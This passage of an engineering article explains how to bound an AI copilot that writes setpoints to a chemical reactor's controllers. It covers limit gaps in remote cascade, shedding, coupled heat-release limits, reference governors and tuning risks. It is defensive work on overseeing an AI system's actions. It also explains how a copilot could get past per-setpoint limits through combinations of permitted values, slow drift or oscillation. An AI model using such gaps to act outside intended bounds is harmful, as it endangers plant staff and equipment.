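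A filter also smooths a setpoint change, but it protects much less than a rate limit because it doesn't cap the speed of the change. With a time constant of ten minutes, a step from 165 to 180 °C brings the filtered setpoint to about 174.5 °C after ten minutes and 179.3 °C after thirty. The filtered setpoint starts rising at 1.5 °C a minute, three times the rate limit above. This initial speed is proportional to the size of the step, so a jump from 165 to 250 °C would start at 8.5 °C a minute.

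### Which limits cover an outside program

An outside program normally sends setpoints in remote cascade mode, where many controllers stop applying some of their limits. *Interesting and Useful Features of the DeltaV PID Controller*, a presentation by Emerson consultant Beall, states that rate limits on control blocks apply only in automatic, while high and low limits also apply in the cascade modes if an engineer selects them in the control options. It adds that the setpoint filter works in automatic and both cascade modes, which DeltaV's built-in documentation does not mention.

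| Block | High and low limits in automatic | High and low limits on an outside program | Rate limit in automatic | Rate limit on an outside program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endress+Hauser PID | Yes | Only with the option on | Yes | No |
| DeltaV PID, from Beall | Yes | Only with the option on | Yes | No |
| Yokogawa FVX110 | Yes | Only with the option on | Yes | None listed |
| Rockwell Automation PPID | Yes | Yes | Yes, if above zero | Yes, if above zero |

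On fieldbus blocks, the option is called "Obey SP limits if Cas or RCas" or something similar. In Endress+Hauser's parameter table, the control options default to zero, so every option starts switched off, and the rate limits default to infinity. With these factory settings, the block limits neither the value nor the rate of change of setpoints that a program writes in remote cascade. An engineer who has set limits of 150 and 180 and seen them stop an operator's bad entry may reasonably but wrongly conclude that they would also stop a copilot's.

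Leaving out the rate limit makes sense in ordinary cascade, where one loop supplies another's setpoint and the inner loop has to respond quickly. Rockwell warns against ramping the setpoint there because it would slow the loop down. Remote cascade probably inherited this omission from cascade, and it suits a program that acts as a fast outer controller. For a copilot that changes a temperature target a few times a day, the missing rate limit matters much more than speed.

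A controller manual excerpted in ManualsLib's *SV variation rate & high/low limiter* describes a different design, which checks the setpoint's rate of change in every control cycle in automatic, cascade and CSV modes. CSV is apparently the mode in which a computer supplies the setpoint. The mode rule therefore varies by product, and an engineer has to look it up for each one.

### One request, three results

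Suppose a copilot asks for 250 °C while the example reactor is at 165, and the rate limit is 0.5 °C a minute.

When a block that clamps is in automatic, the target becomes 180 and the working setpoint reaches it after 30 minutes. After one minute, the working setpoint is only 165.5, and if the temperature hasn't moved yet, the proportional term has closed the cooling valve by a third of a percentage point.

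In remote cascade with the option on, the working setpoint jumps to 180 at once, and the valve moves as suddenly as it would for any 15-degree step. The final temperature is the same as in automatic, but the operator no longer has half an hour before the working setpoint reaches 180.

With the option off, the PID calculation uses the 250 °C setpoint directly. The error is 85 °C, or 28.3% of span, so with a gain of 2 the controller calls for the valve to close by 57 points. The valve was only 40% open, so it shuts completely. It stays shut, or nearly so, because even at 195 °C the reactor is 55 °C below its setpoint. If the uncooled reactor warms by 1 °C a minute, the alarm sounds after 20 minutes and the safety system trips the plant after 30. Until that alarm, the DCS gives no warning unless it has an alarm on the gap between setpoint and measurement.

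An engineer can close most of this gap by switching on one option. According to ManualsOnline, people can change the control options only while the block is in manual or out of service. Somebody therefore has to take the loop out of automatic control briefly to switch the option on, but afterward a copilot that can write only the remote setpoint can't switch it off.

Replacing the missing rate limit is harder. The setpoint filter helps but has the weakness already described. DeltaV's BETA setting can soften the valve's response by scaling the proportional response to a setpoint change. With BETA at zero, the jump to 180 causes no sudden valve movement, and the integral term closes the valve by about 10 points over the first five minutes.

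The output block, which drives the valve, can provide a third limit. According to ManualsLib's *Pr 5350* and Endress+Hauser, output blocks apply their rate limits in cascade and remote cascade as well as in automatic, unlike control blocks. The setpoint of an output block is the valve position. An engineer could limit the cooling valve to closing by 5 points a minute while letting it open at full speed. With a bad setpoint of 250 °C, though, the valve would still be fully closed after eight minutes, so the limit would delay the damage without correcting the setpoint.

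### Output limits

The output limits restrict the valve command after the PID calculation. If the engineers had set a low output limit of 20% on the example reactor, the request for 250 °C could have closed the cooling valve only to 20%. That much cooling might not have kept the reactor below 195 °C, but it would have given the operator more time. The high output limit should stay at 100%, because the loop must be able to open the valve fully when the reactor overheats.

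Output limits depend less on mode than setpoint limits do. Endress+Hauser applies them in every mode but offers an option to drop them in manual, with the remark "Trust the operator to do the right thing." Rockwell's PPID block skips both these limits and the limit on how fast the output may move in manual by default. Rockwell Automation's *PPID clamping, rate of change, and scaling limits* lists a similar setting that skips the setpoint rate limit during interlocks, maintenance and override. Trust in the operator is a sensible reason for these exceptions, but it doesn't extend to a copilot allowed to move the valve in manual.

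### The remote cascade handshake

Before a block accepts setpoints from outside, it goes through an exchange with the program, so that the setpoint doesn't jump when control changes hands. Each value travels with a status. In Endress+Hauser's account, the exchange on the example reactor would go like this:

1. The loop runs in automatic at 165 °C. The block reports 165 in RCAS_OUT with the status "Not Invited", which tells the program that the block isn't ready for it.
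2. An operator sets the target mode to remote cascade. The block changes the status to "Initialization Request".
3. The program copies 165 into RCAS_IN, the remote setpoint, and answers with "Initialization Acknowledge".
4. The block switches to remote cascade and starts using RCAS_IN. From now on the program can move the setpoint.

The program can do all of this over OPC. Yokogawa also requires that remote cascade be one of the block's permitted modes and that neither the temperature measurement nor the remote setpoint have a bad status.

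During the handshake, the block waits for the program's acknowledgment, but Endress+Hauser describes no check that the program starts from 165. A badly written program could acknowledge the request and send 175 in the same message. Only the high and low limits, if enabled, would then restrict the first value.

### Shedding

In remote cascade, the block also checks for signs that the program has failed. If no new value arrives within a set time, or a value arrives with a bad status, the block sheds, meaning it returns to a local mode. An engineer chooses that mode with the SHED_OPT parameter.

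| Shed to | What the example loop does |
|---|---|
| Automatic | Keeps controlling the temperature from its local setpoint, which the operator can change |
| Manual | Leaves the cooling valve where it is, however hot the reactor gets |
| Next permitted mode ("normal shed") | Takes its setpoint from another block if one is available, otherwise goes to automatic |
| Retained target | Goes back to the mode stored from before remote cascade |

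Each choice comes in two versions. With "normal return", the block goes back to remote cascade by itself once the program has repeated the handshake. With "no return", it stays in the local mode until somebody changes it. Endress+Hauser's example uses automatic with normal return, which is convenient for a trusted controller on an unreliable network. For a copilot on a reactor that gives off heat, automatic with no return looks safer because an operator then decides whether to give the loop back to the copilot. Shedding to manual would be a poor choice because it switches off temperature control when the outside program fails.

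It is less clear which setpoint the loop uses after it sheds to automatic. Endress+Hauser's configuration table describes the local setpoint as a value for safe operation if the remote value times out, but the same manual says the outside program supplies that setpoint while the block is in remote cascade. If the program had moved the reactor to 178 °C before it crashed, the loop might return to 165 °C or stay at 178 °C. With the limit option off, it might keep an out-of-range value, because the manual describes the limits in automatic as a check on new entries. An engineer should test this during commissioning by disconnecting the program.

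Endress+Hauser's block counts the timeout in units of 1/32 of a millisecond, so the manual's example of 6,400 is 200 milliseconds, and one minute is 1,920,000. An engineer who enters 60 gets less than 2 milliseconds, and the loop will probably never stay in remote cascade. Entering 0 disables shedding. An engineer might do this to fix a loop that keeps shedding, but if the program stopped, the reactor would stay on its last setpoint until someone noticed. The timeout is in the device's resource block, which holds settings for the whole device, so changing it for one loop may change it for others.

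A timeout of 200 milliseconds suits the program in Endress+Hauser's example, a second controller that reads a water temperature and constantly recalculates the steam setpoint. A copilot built on a language model may take seconds or minutes to produce one setpoint, so engineers would have to allow a much longer timeout or add a small program that repeats the copilot's last value several times a second. If the copilot crashes while the repeater is still running, the block keeps receiving fresh copies of an old value and never sheds, so the repeater has to stop when the copilot stops.

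Shedding also does not protect against a bad value that arrives on time. If a copilot sends 180 °C once a minute with a good status when the correct setpoint is 165 °C, the loop stays in remote cascade indefinitely.

### Writing the setpoint in automatic

A plant can avoid the gaps in remote cascade by leaving the loop in automatic and letting the copilot write the ordinary setpoint, as an operator does. Endress+Hauser allows both people and supervisory software to overwrite the setpoint in this mode. All the setpoint limits apply, including the rate limit, and the operator can enter a different value at any time without changing the mode.

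In this arrangement, the block cannot detect whether the program is still running. Shedding exists only in the remote modes, so after a crash the last setpoint stays in place. That may be acceptable on the example reactor, since every temperature from 150 to 180 °C is supposed to be safe to hold for a long time, and an operator whose shift ends also leaves a setpoint in place. It would be worse for a loop whose setpoint has to follow changing conditions, such as a cooling flow that must rise with the feed.

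Neither mode lets the engineers give the copilot a narrower setpoint range than the operator's. Endress+Hauser notes that a function block cannot identify the source of a write, and the block has only one pair of setpoint limits. If the engineers want to keep the copilot between 160 and 170 °C while operators have the full range, they need to limit the copilot's setpoint before it reaches the loop. Beall describes one way to do this with standard parts in an ordinary cascade. The outer loop's output limits restrict the setpoint it sends to the inner loop, but not a setpoint that an operator enters there. Limits on the size of each setpoint change, or on the total movement in a day, need custom logic.

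### Command sources in Rockwell's PPID block

Rockwell's block does distinguish between writers. Alongside the loop modes, it has a list of command sources, and the highest active source controls the loop. From highest to lowest, they are:

1. Hand, in which wiring or logic outside the block drives the valve
2. Out of service
3. Maintenance
4. Override, for priority logic
5. External, for commands from outside the controller
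6. Program, locked or unlocked
7. Operator, locked or unlocked

A copilot would use the External source and write its setpoint to XSet_SP. The block clamps and ramps that value just as it does an operator's. This protection doesn't depend on an option that someone has to remember to set, which is an advantage over the fieldbus blocks. The External source is off by default, so nobody can connect a copilot this way by accident.

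Because External ranks above the operator, an operator apparently can't take back an unlocked loop with an ordinary request once a copilot has acquired it. The operator can lock the loop beforehand, and by default External does not break the lock. Maintenance outranks External and accepts the operator's commands, but it also bypasses every interlock that the engineers have marked as bypassable. An operator who used it only to correct a bad setpoint would therefore weaken other protections.

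Engineers can avoid this with settings that permanently assign each kind of command. They can give the setpoint to External and leave the loop mode and valve output with the operator. The copilot can then change only the setpoint. The operator can't type over that setpoint, but can put the loop in manual and move the valve at any time. An input can also block External from acquiring the loop, and the engineers could connect it to a switch on the operator's screen.

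The PPID block has no timeout for an external program, so if the copilot stops sending setpoints, the loop stays at the last one. Rockwell's list of conditions that make a setpoint count as failed includes invalid limits and a cascade input that isn't a valid number, but not a loss of updates from an external program. The check for invalid numbers also covers only the cascade input, so an engineer should test what the block does with a malformed value in XSet_SP. Even if the copilot hands the loop back properly, the operator inherits its last setpoint, because by default the block copies the active value into the settings of the inactive sources to prevent a jump. After a clamped request for 250 °C, the operator would take over a reactor with a target of 180 °C and would have to enter 165 °C to restore the original target.

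## Choosing the operating envelope, and harm that stays inside it

A controller can hold a temperature setpoint at or below 180 °C, but an engineer has to choose that number. If the choice is bad, a copilot can damage the plant without exceeding a limit. Even with good limits on each setpoint, two permitted values can be dangerous together, and a value that is fine in steady running can be wrong during start-up.

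### Working inward from the design limit

Engineers start with the condition that would damage equipment or release chemicals. They set the trip below that, the alarm below the trip, and the highest setpoint below the alarm. Each gap has to be large enough to allow for measurement error and the time the next protection takes to act.

Nuclear plants have a formal method for placing the trip. US rules, as summarized in NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), a guide from the nuclear regulator, require automatic protection to correct an abnormal situation before the plant exceeds a safety limit. The guide endorses an industry standard, and a commenter in NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021) quotes its formula for a rising measurement:

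$$S = A - U$$

Here $S$ is the highest acceptable trip setting, $A$ is the value at which the safety analysis assumes the protection starts to act, and $U$ is the total measurement uncertainty. Another commenter points out that the protective action takes time, so $A$ has to leave a margin for what the process does in the meantime.

Suppose the example reactor vessel has a design limit of 220 °C. When the trip shuts off the feed, the liquid already in the vessel keeps reacting and can heat up by another 15 °C, so $A$ is 205 °C. If the trip's sensor and logic can be wrong by 5 °C, the trip can be set no higher than 200 °C. The engineers chose 195 °C, which leaves 5 °C to spare.

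Even $U$ involves judgment. NRC gives the example of a transmitter that may drift by 0.25% of its span every six months but runs for 24 months between calibrations. Adding the drifts from the four periods gives 1%, or 3 °C on the reactor's 300-degree span. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.5%, or 1.5 °C. The smaller figure is right only if the drift in one period is independent of the drift in the next, so a sensor that always drifts the same way needs the full 3 °C allowance.

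The gap between alarm and trip is mostly a matter of time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide the distance from the alarm to the hazard by the speed at which the measurement is moving:

$$t = \frac{P_{\text{hazard}} - P_{\text{alarm}}}{dP/dt}$$

If the uncooled example reactor warms by 1 °C a minute at 165 °C, and its heat release grows by 1% per degree, it takes about 24 minutes to go from 185 to 220 °C. The trip acts in less than ten minutes. Assuming a constant 1 °C a minute gives 35 minutes, which is too optimistic because the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. Akintoye and Harrow check their estimates against a dynamic simulation for this reason.

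They also cite an industry guideline that an alarm counts as a safety protection only if operators have at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond. They simulated three failures on a xylene recovery column, and in all three operators had much less time than that. In one, a loss of refrigerant, the alarm at 80 °C left too little time before a compressor reached its 120 °C limit. By the same guideline, the alarm on the example reactor is borderline at best, so the plant should rely on the trip.

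Engineers without a simulation can estimate the speed from plant records. Mahoney, Koltsova and Brooks (2016), in *The Role of Process History in Reducing False Alarms*, suggest using readings ten minutes apart to filter out noise. They warn that this gives only a lower bound, because the process moves faster in a real upset than in normal operation.

The last gap is between the alarm and the highest setpoint, because the temperature can rise above its setpoint. If the loop can overshoot by 3 °C after a large step, and noise and sensor error add 2 °C, a highest setpoint of 180 °C leaves just enough room below the alarm at 185 °C.

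| Limit | Value | Margin below the limit above it |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel design limit | 220 °C | |
| Value assumed in the safety analysis | 205 °C | 15 °C for heat released after the feed stops |
| Trip | 195 °C | 5 °C for measurement error, 5 °C spare |
| High alarm | 185 °C | 10 °C for the operator to respond |
| Highest setpoint | 180 °C | 3 °C for overshoot, 2 °C for noise and sensor error |

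The low setpoint limit needs its own justification. Below 150 °C, the example reaction slows down and unreacted feed collects in the vessel. If the temperature later rises, that feed can react all at once. An engineer who thought the limit was only there for product quality might relax it for a copilot without realizing that it also protects the vessel.

### Safe limits and integrity operating windows

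US plants covered by the process-safety rules should already have most of these numbers. The OSHA regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) requires safe upper and lower limits for items such as temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions. It separately requires written procedures to include operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and the steps to correct a deviation. The operating limits normally lie inside the safe limits, which gives the operator room to correct a deviation before the plant reaches a safe limit.

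Plants often mix the two up. *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, an article by two safety consultants in Chemical Processing, reports that some sites keep only one set of limits and don't make clear which kind it is. Some companies also use "safe operating limit" for a limit that is not the safe limit in the regulation. Other sites point auditors to the alarm settings in the DCS, many of which engineers chose for product quality or smooth operation. So an engineer who copies a copilot's range from the alarm list may be using numbers that nobody has checked for safety. The article recommends comparing the limits with the plant's hazard analysis and equipment records, which would also reveal a missing limit on, say, reactor temperature.

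Safe limits mainly guard against sudden failure. For slower damage, refineries use integrity operating windows, which limit the process conditions that affect how fast pressure equipment and piping deteriorate. The American Petroleum Institute (API) describes the method in Recommended Practice 584, first published in 2014. Inspectioneering, a trade journal, dates the current edition to December 2021.

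API sorts the limits by how quickly the damage occurs. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) gives the usual time scales, and AIChE (2020), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, gives refinery examples:

- Beyond a critical limit, equipment deteriorates within hours to days. Acidic water at the top of a crude distillation tower can corrode the metal this fast, so refineries often put an alarm on it.
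- Beyond a standard limit, the damage takes weeks or months. More sulfur in the feed, for instance, speeds up corrosion above 260 °C.
- Informational limits cover conditions that operators can't readily control but that may cause trouble later, such as nitrogen in the feed.

Standard limits are hard to enforce with a setpoint block because they depend on duration. Suppose the example reactor's cooling coil corrodes noticeably faster above 175 °C, and the engineers can accept 200 hours above that temperature between inspections. Setting the block's high limit to 175 °C rules out useful short runs, but setting it to 180 °C allows the copilot to stay at 179 °C all year. Enforcing the 200-hour limit requires a separate counter of hours above 175 °C.

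Staying inside the window doesn't guarantee a long equipment life either. According to Inspectioneering, damage within the limits should be predictable but may not be slow. The prediction also assumes a certain way of running the plant. AIChE describes the windows as a way to keep an inspection plan's assumptions valid while the unit runs. If the plan assumed an average of 165 °C and a copilot raises it to 174 °C for a better yield, the plant may need to inspect the coil sooner, even though the copilot never crossed a limit.

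Many plants may not notice the change. *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (Hall, 2024) reports that sites often define windows but seldom set up a full program to manage them, and let the programs they do set up lapse. Such a plant has a list of limits from a past study but no one assigned to check whether the copilot has made the list out of date.

### Two permitted setpoints that overheat the reactor

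The example reactor has separate limits on two setpoints, 150 to 180 °C for the temperature and 15 to 24 m³/h for the feed. Suppose the reaction releases 40 kW for each m³/h of feed at 165 °C, and 1% more, compounding, for every degree above that. The heat release in kilowatts is

$$Q = 40\,F \times 1.01^{\,T-165}$$

where $F$ is the feed and $T$ the temperature. The cooling system can remove 1,000 kW with its valve fully open.

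| Feed | Temperature | Heat release | Within 1,000 kW of cooling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m³/h | 165 °C | 800 kW | Yes |
| 24 m³/h | 165 °C | 960 kW | Yes |
| 20 m³/h | 180 °C | 929 kW | Yes |
| 24 m³/h | 180 °C | 1,115 kW | No |

Both setpoints in the last row are at their limits and pass their individual checks, so the control system accepts them, but together they produce 115 kW more heat than the cooling can remove. The cooling valve opens fully and the temperature keeps rising. If 800 kW with no cooling warms the reactor by 1 °C a minute, the surplus warms it by about 0.14 °C a minute at first and faster as it gets hotter. The temperature rises from 180 °C to the alarm in about 28 minutes and reaches the trip about 35 minutes later, so the operator has time to cut the feed.

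An operator might not predict this from the valve position. With the valve 40% open, the cooling water already removes 800 kW of heat. Opening the valve fully adds only 200 kW, because each extra liter of water carries away less heat than the one before.

Only about 5% of the permitted combinations exceed the cooling capacity, so a few random tests could easily miss them. They are also the combinations with the most feed and the highest temperature, so a copilot asked to raise production would move directly toward them.

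Mahoney and colleagues describe the same weakness in alarm limits, which engineers nearly always define on one variable even though many real constraints are relationships between several. In one of their cases, a plant with two fan-driven coolers side by side needed an alarm for when a fan stopped. One cooler's outlet temperature limit was so high that it missed stopped fans in cool conditions. The other's was low enough to catch every stopped fan but also triggered alarms in normal running. No fixed temperature limit could catch every stopped fan without false alarms, so they recommend monitoring the difference between the outlet and outdoor temperatures, or the heat removed.

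Engineers can make separate limits safe by tightening them. On the example reactor, they could keep the full feed range and cap the temperature at 169 °C, or keep the full temperature range and cap the feed at 21.5 m³/h. Both options are simple and work in a standard block, but they exclude many safe combinations. The first, for example, rules out 20 m³/h at 180 °C.

### Limits that depend on the rest of the plant

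A coupled limit keeps those combinations available. Rearranging the heat formula gives the highest feed for any temperature:

$$F_{\max} = \frac{1000}{40 \times 1.01^{\,T-165}}$$

This allows 23.8 m³/h at 170 °C and 21.5 m³/h at 180 °C, and the ordinary limit of 24 still applies. Using all 1,000 kW would leave no cooling in reserve for a disturbance, so engineers would probably use 950 or less. They could also calculate the heat release and set one high limit on it, which operators may find easier to follow.

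The check is safer if its formula uses the higher of the setpoint and the measurement for both temperature and feed. Suppose the reactor is at 180 °C with a feed of 20, and the copilot lowers the temperature setpoint to 165. A check that uses only setpoints then permits a feed of 24, but the reactor is still close to 180 °C, so the extra feed produces the 1,115 kW that the limit was supposed to prevent. The check also has to run on every temperature write and every feed write, since either can create the bad combination.

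This protection depends on accurate inputs. A flowmeter that reads 5% low makes the calculated heat 5% too low, and the cooling capacity drops when the coil gets dirty or the water is warm. If the real capacity falls to 900 kW while the reactor runs at 929 kW, the plant is outside its envelope even though nobody has written anything. A limit that only checks writes will block the next bad write, but someone still has to cut the feed or lower the temperature. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a simulated reactor used to test language-model agents. After fouling, the temperature kept rising with the cooling at its maximum until the software lowered the feed setpoint.

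Continually changing limits are also hard for operators to manage, according to Chemical Processing's *Heed the Warning*, which adds that different programs in one plant may hold conflicting limits for the same measurement. If a feed of 23 on the example reactor is accepted in the morning and refused in the afternoon, the screen needs to show the operator the current limit and the reason for it.

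Start-up needs different limits. With the reactor at 90 °C the reaction barely runs, so the operator has to bring in feed slowly. The normal minimum of 15 m³/h is far too high. In half an hour it would add 7.5 m³ of almost unreacted liquid, which could release about 300 kWh of heat at the rate in the example. If it all reacted faster than the cooling could respond, the temperature would rise by about 22 °C. At 165 °C that is enough to set off the alarm.

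The federal rule requires plants to have separate written steps for each operating phase, including normal operation, temporary operation, and start-up after a long maintenance shutdown or an emergency. Limits set for one phase can stay in place long after it ends. Mahoney and colleagues found temperature alarms that had been active for an entire year because engineers had set them for a heat-recovery method the plant used only briefly during commissioning.

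A plant can store limits for every state, but two setpoints, each with a high and a low limit in five states, already require 20 numbers to be derived and kept current. The control system also has to identify the plant's current state. It should do this from measurements or the operator's selection, because a copilot that could declare the reactor to be in steady running could choose its own limits. A simpler policy is to accept copilot writes only in steady running. Operators then get no setpoint help during start-up, when they are busiest, but a mistake is also harder to predict then.

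### Small moves, fast moves and oscillation

A limit on step size, meaning how far a copilot can move a setpoint in one write, is nearly useless on its own. If the limit is 1 °C for a temperature setpoint, one faulty request does little before someone can react, but a program can send fifteen 1 °C changes in a second.

Engineers can add a waiting time between writes. A loop that behaves like a simple first-order system, with a delay $\theta$ and a time constant $\tau$, gets within 2% of a new setpoint after

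$$W = \theta + \tau \ln 50 \approx \theta + 4\tau$$

With a 5-minute delay and a 10-minute time constant, $W$ is about 45 minutes. Without such a wait, a copilot targeting 170 °C could set 170, read only 166 a few minutes later, treat the move as too small and set 174 before the process had finished responding to the first write.

A wait based on the temperature loop may be too short. If the copilot judges its moves by a two-hour laboratory test of the product, a 45-minute wait still allows two or three moves before the first result arrives. The wait has to match the slowest measurement the copilot relies on. The 45-minute wait would also stop the copilot from promptly correcting a bad move, so engineers may want to exempt moves back toward the previous value. They also need to recalculate the wait whenever someone retunes the loop.

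Even with both limits, fifteen moves of 1 °C take the reactor from 165 to 180 °C in ten and a half hours, without anyone having decided that it should run at 180. No single move would worry an operator, and a shift change may happen partway through.

A cumulative limit addresses this drift. The engineers could record 165 °C as an approved baseline and let the copilot move no more than 5 °C from it. With the temperature capped at 170 °C, even the maximum feed produces only 1,009 kW, so this limit also removes almost all of the heat problem. If the baseline resets to the current setpoint every midnight, however, the copilot can still reach 180 °C in three days. Letting only a person change the baseline prevents that, but it adds another approval that an operator may give out of habit. It also blocks some legitimate changes, such as adjustments for a seasonal shift in feed quality.

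A limit on distance from the baseline does nothing about oscillation. A copilot that keeps moving the setpoint between 170 and 180 °C stays within the block's limits, and its average never changes. The swings wear out the valve, repeatedly stress the metal and send uneven product downstream. They can also grow inside the loop. In the standard second-order model of a control loop, the largest amplification is

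$$M = \frac{1}{2\zeta\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$$

where $\zeta$, the damping ratio, measures how quickly the loop's own swings die out, and the formula holds below about 0.7. For a poorly damped loop with $\zeta = 0.2$, $M$ is about 2.6. If the setpoint swings smoothly by 5 °C on either side of 175 at the worst frequency, the temperature swings by nearly 13 °C and peaks at about 188. That is above the alarm, although the setpoint never exceeds 180.

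Such resonance is unlikely on the example reactor because the wait between writes makes the moves too slow to cause it. To reduce the wear and the uneven product, engineers can cap the total distance the setpoint travels in a day, counting moves in both directions. A cap of 10 °C would allow five moves up and five back. Once the copilot reaches the cap, it can't make a useful correction until the next day, so the operator has to be able to take over.

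### Reference governors

All of these limits are rules of thumb about what the plant can tolerate. A reference governor replaces some of them with a prediction. It is a program that sits between the requested setpoint and an existing control loop, and *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (2022) compares it to a filter. It uses a model of the plant to predict how much of the requested change the plant can take without violating a constraint, and passes on only that much.

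In the version set out in *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (2024), the governor solves a small optimization problem at each time step $n$:

$$\kappa_n^* = \max_{0 \le \kappa \le 1} \kappa \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big(v_{n-1} + \kappa\,(r_n - v_{n-1}),\ \hat{x}_n\big) \in O_n$$

and then applies

$$v_n = v_{n-1} + \kappa_n^*\,(r_n - v_{n-1})$$

Here $r_n$ is the requested setpoint, $v_n$ is the setpoint the loop receives, and $\hat{x}_n$ is the estimated plant state, such as temperatures and flows. The set $O_n$ contains the combinations of setpoint and state from which the model predicts no violation, now or later, if the setpoint then stays constant. The loop receives the requested setpoint when $\kappa = 1$ and keeps its old one when $\kappa = 0$.

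Suppose the copilot requests a move from 165 °C and 20 m³/h to 180 °C and 24 m³/h in the example reactor. The governor searches the straight line between the two points. If it checks only the heat balance after the reactor has settled, the largest acceptable $\kappa$ is about 0.66, so the loops receive 174.9 °C and 22.6 m³/h, which produce 1,000 kW. *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) treats this settled condition as a requirement separate from staying within the constraints on the way there. A full governor would also check the temperature overshoot, and might hold the setpoints back for a while before they reach those values.

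The method guarantees that if the plant's initial state and setpoint belong to the set, the constraints hold at every later step. The proof works because keeping the old setpoint ($\kappa = 0$) is always an option. That setpoint was acceptable one step earlier, and the set is built so that keeping it remains acceptable.

The guarantee applies to the model, and the real reactor may behave differently. If its heat release grows by 1.5% per degree instead of 1%, the operating point the governor allowed produces about 1,050 kW, and the reactor slowly overheats without a warning from the governor. Keeping 50 kW in reserve would have limited the setpoints to about 172.6 °C and 22.0 m³/h, where the real reactor releases about 986 kW. But that reserve isn't enough if fouling has cut the cooling capacity to 900 kW.

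Researchers have only partly addressed this weakness. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* builds an allowance for bounded errors into the set, which helps as long as the real errors stay within the assumed bounds. Wider bounds are safer but make the governor reject more good requests. *Reference Governor Design in the Presence of Uncertain Polynomial Constraints* (2022) noted that few results were available for plants with uncertain parameters, which include most chemical reactors. The paper from the same year on adaptive control pairs a governor with a controller that corrects for differences between model and plant during operation.

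Vyas and colleagues used a looser form of the same idea with language models. After a fault, their agents proposed temperature, level and feed setpoints for the simulated reactor, and a simulation tested each proposal before the software applied it. Fixed rules rejected any proposal that broke a limit or led to too slow a recovery, and the model could then try again a limited number of times. With the cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini found acceptable setpoints in all ten runs, after about two retries on average. GPT-4o-mini did so in four of ten. These are small, older models, so current ones may well need fewer attempts. The retries suggest that the check was useful, since it stopped proposals that would otherwise have gone straight to the loops. But Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a representative plant model and can't test a response to a fault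 that nobody has modeled.

For the example reactor, a fixed limit on calculated heat release provides most of the protection a governor would, with much less effort. A governor makes more sense when the transition itself is dangerous, such as when a large temperature change could overshoot. Either way, someone has to keep checking the model against the plant. If the measured cooling demand differs from the prediction by more than the 50 kW reserve for an hour, the control system could stop accepting the copilot's writes and alert the operator. That would catch a slowly fouling coil, but it would be too slow for a failed cooling pump, which would overheat the reactor long before the hour was up.

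## Controller tuning

A setpoint limit protects the plant only if the loop can hold its setpoint, and a bad tuning write can impair that ability. There is still a good case for letting software help with tuning. Skogestad and Grimholt (2012) remark in *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning* that a visit to a process plant usually reveals many badly tuned PID controllers, and few plants have engineers to spare for retuning them.

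### Gain, integral time and derivative time

Raising the gain makes the loop correct faster, until each correction starts to overshoot and causes the next error.

A shorter integral time is also more aggressive, because the valve then moves faster while an error persists. That is easy to get backward.

The derivative time sets how strongly the valve responds to how fast the error is changing. Increasing it can reduce overshoot, but it also amplifies sensor noise, so engineers leave it at zero on many process loops.

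A bad tuning write can go unnoticed because all three settings act on the error. When the temperature is at its setpoint, the error is zero, so the gain contributes nothing whether it is 2 or 20. Most commercial blocks also keep the valve where it is when someone changes the tuning, so the operator sees the same flat line as before. The new settings start to matter when the steam pressure drops or the feed changes, possibly days later and on another shift.

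### A feed heater worked through

Suppose a steam heater warms the feed to the example reactor, and a controller moves the steam valve to control the heater's outlet temperature. An engineer opens the valve by 1 percentage point. The temperature doesn't change for 2 minutes, which is the dead time $\theta$. It then climbs toward a final rise of 2 °C, so the process gain $k$ is 2 °C per percentage point. The first 63% of that rise takes 10 minutes, which is the time constant $\tau$.

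SIMC, a widely taught tuning method, turns these numbers into controller settings:

$$K = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{\tau}{\tau_c+\theta} \qquad T_i = \min\big(\tau,\ 4(\tau_c+\theta)\big)$$

The engineer chooses only $\tau_c$, the desired closed-loop time constant. Skogestad and Grimholt recommend setting it equal to the dead time for the tightest control that is still smooth. With $\tau_c$ at 2 minutes, the gain is ½ × 10/4 = 1.25% of valve travel per °C. The integral time is the smaller of 10 and 16 minutes, which is 10 minutes.

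To see how close this loop is to instability, follow one swing around it. The temperature rises, the controller closes the valve, and the temperature falls some time later. For swings of one particular period, the correction arrives so late that it reinforces the next swing. Here that period is 8 minutes, and the returning swing is only 32% as large as the original, so it dies out. The gain would have to rise by a factor of 3.14 before the swing came back at full size. Engineers call this factor the gain margin, and for the heater it is

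$$M = \frac{T_i\,\omega\,\sqrt{1+\tau^2\omega^2}}{K\,k\,\sqrt{1+T_i^2\omega^2}} \quad\text{where}\quad \arctan(\tau\omega)-\arctan(T_i\,\omega)+\theta\omega=\frac{\pi}{2}$$

and $\omega$ is the frequency of the reinforcing swing in radians per minute. Below 1, the swings grow. The phase margin measures the same danger in terms of delay, and dividing it by the frequency at which it applies gives the extra dead time that the loop could tolerate.

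| Gain (% per °C) | Integral time | Gain margin | Phase margin | Extra dead time tolerated | Gain margin if the process gain doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10 min | 3.14 | 61° | 4.3 min | 1.57 |
| 2.5 | 10 min | 1.57 | 33° | 1.1 min | 0.79 |
| 1.25 | 2.5 min | 1.87 | 16° | 0.8 min | 0.94 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 min | 0.94 | None | None | 0.47 |

Skogestad and Grimholt give 1.7 as a typical minimum gain margin and 30° as a typical minimum phase margin. Doubling the gain alone puts the loop narrowly below the gain margin minimum, but it still meets the phase margin minimum. Cutting the integral time alone leaves an acceptable gain margin but a phase margin far below the minimum, so the loop would pass a check of gain margin only, even though 47 seconds of extra delay could destabilize it.

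Together, the two changes make the loop unstable. The temperature oscillates with a period of about 11 minutes, and the swings double in size roughly every 50 minutes until the valve reaches its output limits. At first, the swings would be hard to tell from ordinary noise.

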